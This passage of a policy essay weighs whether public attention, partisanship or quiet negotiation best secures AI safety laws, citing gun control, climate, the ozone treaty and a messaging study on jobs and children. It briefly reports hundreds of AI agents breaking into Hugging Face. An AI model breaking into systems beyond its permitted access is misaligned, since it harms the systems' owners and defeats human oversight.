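However, the thesis is that attention makes bills fail, and these figures leave out the bills that failed. Curry and Lee also followed 254 policies that majority parties had announced as priorities from 1985 onwards. The parties got nothing they wanted on 49 per cent of them, and most of what they wanted on only 20 per cent. These results do not by themselves support the thesis, because most obscure bills fail too. A proper test would compare prominent and obscure bills that started with equally broad support.

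*The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, an article in the student magazine *Brown Political Review*, makes the most damaging objection, which is that some bills may get little coverage because both parties already support them. If so, keeping a controversial bill out of the news would not help it pass. The record of bills passed would look the same whether low coverage led to agreement or resulted from it. The article adds that the Senate passed a large infrastructure bill in 2021 with votes from both parties and plenty of press coverage.

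Gun control is another counterexample. Slow Boring listed a 2013 bill on background checks among those that failed because of high attention. But in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators helped pass the first major federal gun law in nearly thirty years. It was much weaker than most Democrats wanted. Attention can evidently help a bipartisan bill pass, though perhaps only a modest one.

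### Whether conflict would make one party hostile

Some supporters of AI safety worry less about public attention than about one party coming to oppose safety measures. The measures would then last only while the other party was in power. If each party has an even chance of winning every election, the party that supports the measures has a one in eight chance of winning three in a row (0.5³). A policy that changes with the government is poorly suited to a danger that requires decades of continuous precautions.

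Other issues have become partisan over time. The National Rifle Association concentrated on hunting and marksmanship until 1977, when activists took over its annual meeting and committed the organisation to fighting gun control. The American parties moved far apart on guns over the following decades. On climate, the 2008 Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, wanted to cap emissions, but within a few years hardly any Republicans in Congress supported a cap. British Conservatives took much longer to turn against net zero.

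These histories show that a party can turn against a policy, but not that campaigning caused the change. Competition between parties can also make them more committed to a policy, as it did with British climate policy in 2006. Greg Abbott halted data centre permits in Texas while a Democrat was promising a moratorium. In both cases, each side feared losing voters who cared about the issue. A party is more likely to turn against a policy if its supporters see it as something their opponents want, or if the party's leader attacks the policy.

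Under Biden, Republican voters were more concerned about AI than Democrats were, but by October 2026 they were less concerned. This shift is worrying because experiments by Druckman and his colleagues suggest that better arguments may not change their minds once the parties are sharply divided. But several Republican governors still want state AI rules, so complete Republican hostility to AI safety remains a prediction.

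An issue can also become well known without dividing the parties. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and many Americans stopped buying the cans. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting those gases, by 83 votes to 0. This counts against Leicht's view that treaties need to stay away from public attention, though specialists did negotiate the details. Limits were unusually easy for the industry to accept because, unlike AI developers, it had substitutes to sell, and DuPont, the largest American producer, had come to support international limits.

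### Who decides when few people are watching

When voters ignore an issue, organised business usually gets the rules it wants, as Culpepper found with hostile takeovers. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* quotes Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman, as saying that if nobody else cares much, "the special interest will get its way". One remark proves little, but the reasoning is sound, because a company knows how a representative voted even when newspapers do not report it, and most voters would not know.

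A proposed ban on state AI laws passed the House inside a budget bill, and some of the bill's supporters did not notice it. The ban failed in the Senate after governors, attorneys general and campaigners objected.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, argues that safety experts relied too much on private access to companies and officials, leaving a gap that lobbyists, populist politicians and even violent individuals filled. A protest in San Francisco that March, which called on AI companies to stop racing each other, drew a couple of hundred people at most.

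Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that arguments for AI safety would never outweigh the industry's money and influence without help from groups that have power of their own. He wants to bring in people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He says that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups will shape what it passes.

Leicht answers that supporters of regulation have wealthy funders, detailed proposals and contacts in Washington, unlike poor charities fighting the tobacco industry. He expects the threat of public anger to put much of the pressure on companies, because those that refuse moderate rules now risk harsher ones later. Some events fit this account. Supporters of Alex Bores outspent his opponents in Manhattan, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026.

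But OpenAI did so after break-ins that had drawn a Senate inquiry, whereas in the quieter years from 2023 companies made voluntary promises and Congress passed no law on advanced models. The threat of public anger also depends on someone outside the negotiations being willing to carry it out, because companies have little reason to fear an angry public if the negotiators have agreed to keep people calm.

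Leicht also objects, in his interview with Transformer, that a broad movement would end up dropping extinction, which he thinks should be the central concern. Transformer replies that the public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so people who worry about it may need allies to get any attention for it.

### Campaigning on jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which worries might move people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person therefore saw each message about three times on average.

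Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst in every group, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The result is less discouraging than it looks, because AI safety covers misuse, including for weapons of mass destruction, as well as loss of control. Messages about these weapons appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a campaign about terrorists using AI might reach people whom a campaign about extinction would not.

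The test only compares messages with each other, so the winning message might still persuade hardly anyone to act. It also relied on what people said would make them act, and nobody checked whether they did. Each theme had only three messages, so its score depended heavily on their wording, and one unpopular message lowered the score for mental health. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

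Trippenbach and colleagues offer some behavioural evidence from Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the well-known extinction warnings of 2023. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. However, searching takes little effort, and interest after a shocking story often fades.

The step from concrete harms to laws against catastrophe is the harder part of the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help with greater dangers. They compare this to how worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit that the anger might lead only to age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans.

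California passed separate laws on chatbot harms and advanced models. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots after the suicides of several teenagers. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks, but it does not cover the testing of advanced models. Newsom had signed a law on those models two weeks earlier, though its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had been working on the subject since before the suicides became news. Public anger in California led to a law against the harm people were angry about, but one state in one year can't rule out a later effect on laws about advanced models.

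### Whether quiet agreements last

An agreement reached out of public view is useful only if it survives a change of government or political mood. Agreements on AI safety have a poor record of surviving such changes. Whittlestone contrasts the Bletchley summit of 2023 with the Paris summit of 2025, where JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Labour shelved its promised AI bill without much protest, because few voters knew about the promise. The testing institutes in Britain and the United States did survive, though both dropped "safety" from their names.

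Agreements made more publicly have not always lasted either. The Conservatives now want to repeal the Climate Change Act, and the EU delayed parts of its AI Act within two years of passing them. The Bank of England's independence has lasted much longer, but fear of how investors would react if it ended may have helped to protect it. These cases are too few and too different to show that publicity makes agreements last, but they suggest that laws and permanent bodies are harder to abandon than promises.

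Quiet agreements may also provoke a stronger reaction later. In *Politicising science*, Warren Pearce and Hartley suggest that depoliticisation suppresses debate until it erupts, as in the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump. This is more an assertion than a finding, and the long calm over British interest rates counts against it. The referendums on European treaties fit the claim better, since voters rejected agreements that most of their parties supported.

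### The voters' right to decide

One could object that voters should decide the rules for AI, even if private negotiations produced better laws. These rules determine how much danger people must accept, who pays to reduce it and who may build the systems. Experts can estimate the danger but have no special authority to say how much of it others should accept. Peter Lilley made much the same argument about interest rates in 1997.

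Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, argue that the way people talk about AI already limits democratic choice. They closely read 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT appeared. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people they call catastrophists and five by critics of both. The other three presented several views.

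They found that enthusiasts and catastrophists both often write as if AI will affect "humanity" as a whole, which hides that some groups will lose much more than others and makes it harder for those groups to organise. Catastrophists especially describe AI as slipping out of control, which draws attention away from the people who choose to build it. Calls for urgent action leave little time for public debate and favour those who claim to know what to do, often AI companies. Wood would call this discursive depoliticisation, which can happen even when AI is widely discussed.

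The study interprets texts that the researchers picked for their prominence. It did not measure whether readers came to feel they had less choice. Its claim that talk of rapid progress and machines acting by themselves went well beyond the evidence is also harder to maintain after hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But its democratic argument still holds, because even when a danger is urgent, people have to choose between a pause, strict licensing and accepting more risk.

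Leicht says that the democratic objection keeps him up at night. He answers that voters elect representatives to work on difficult problems during their terms, and can judge the results afterwards. He would give representatives until at least the next presidential election to produce something. This reasonably describes how representative government deals with most technical subjects, and few people want a national campaign about every safety standard.

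But he also proposes that the industry and supporters of regulation use their political spending to persuade politicians not to raise the issue. Elected representatives may have a right to try first, but donors have no right to decide what candidates discuss.

Voters also need somebody to offer an alternative if they are to judge the results later. If both parties help to write a quiet agreement, neither has much reason to campaign against it. Once the Conservatives had accepted Bank of England independence, voters who disliked it had no major party to vote for. They could still see what the Bank's committee had decided, because the Bank had to publish its minutes and votes. An agreement on AI safety could include a similar publication requirement without a mass campaign, but voluntary promises between companies and ministers usually lack one.
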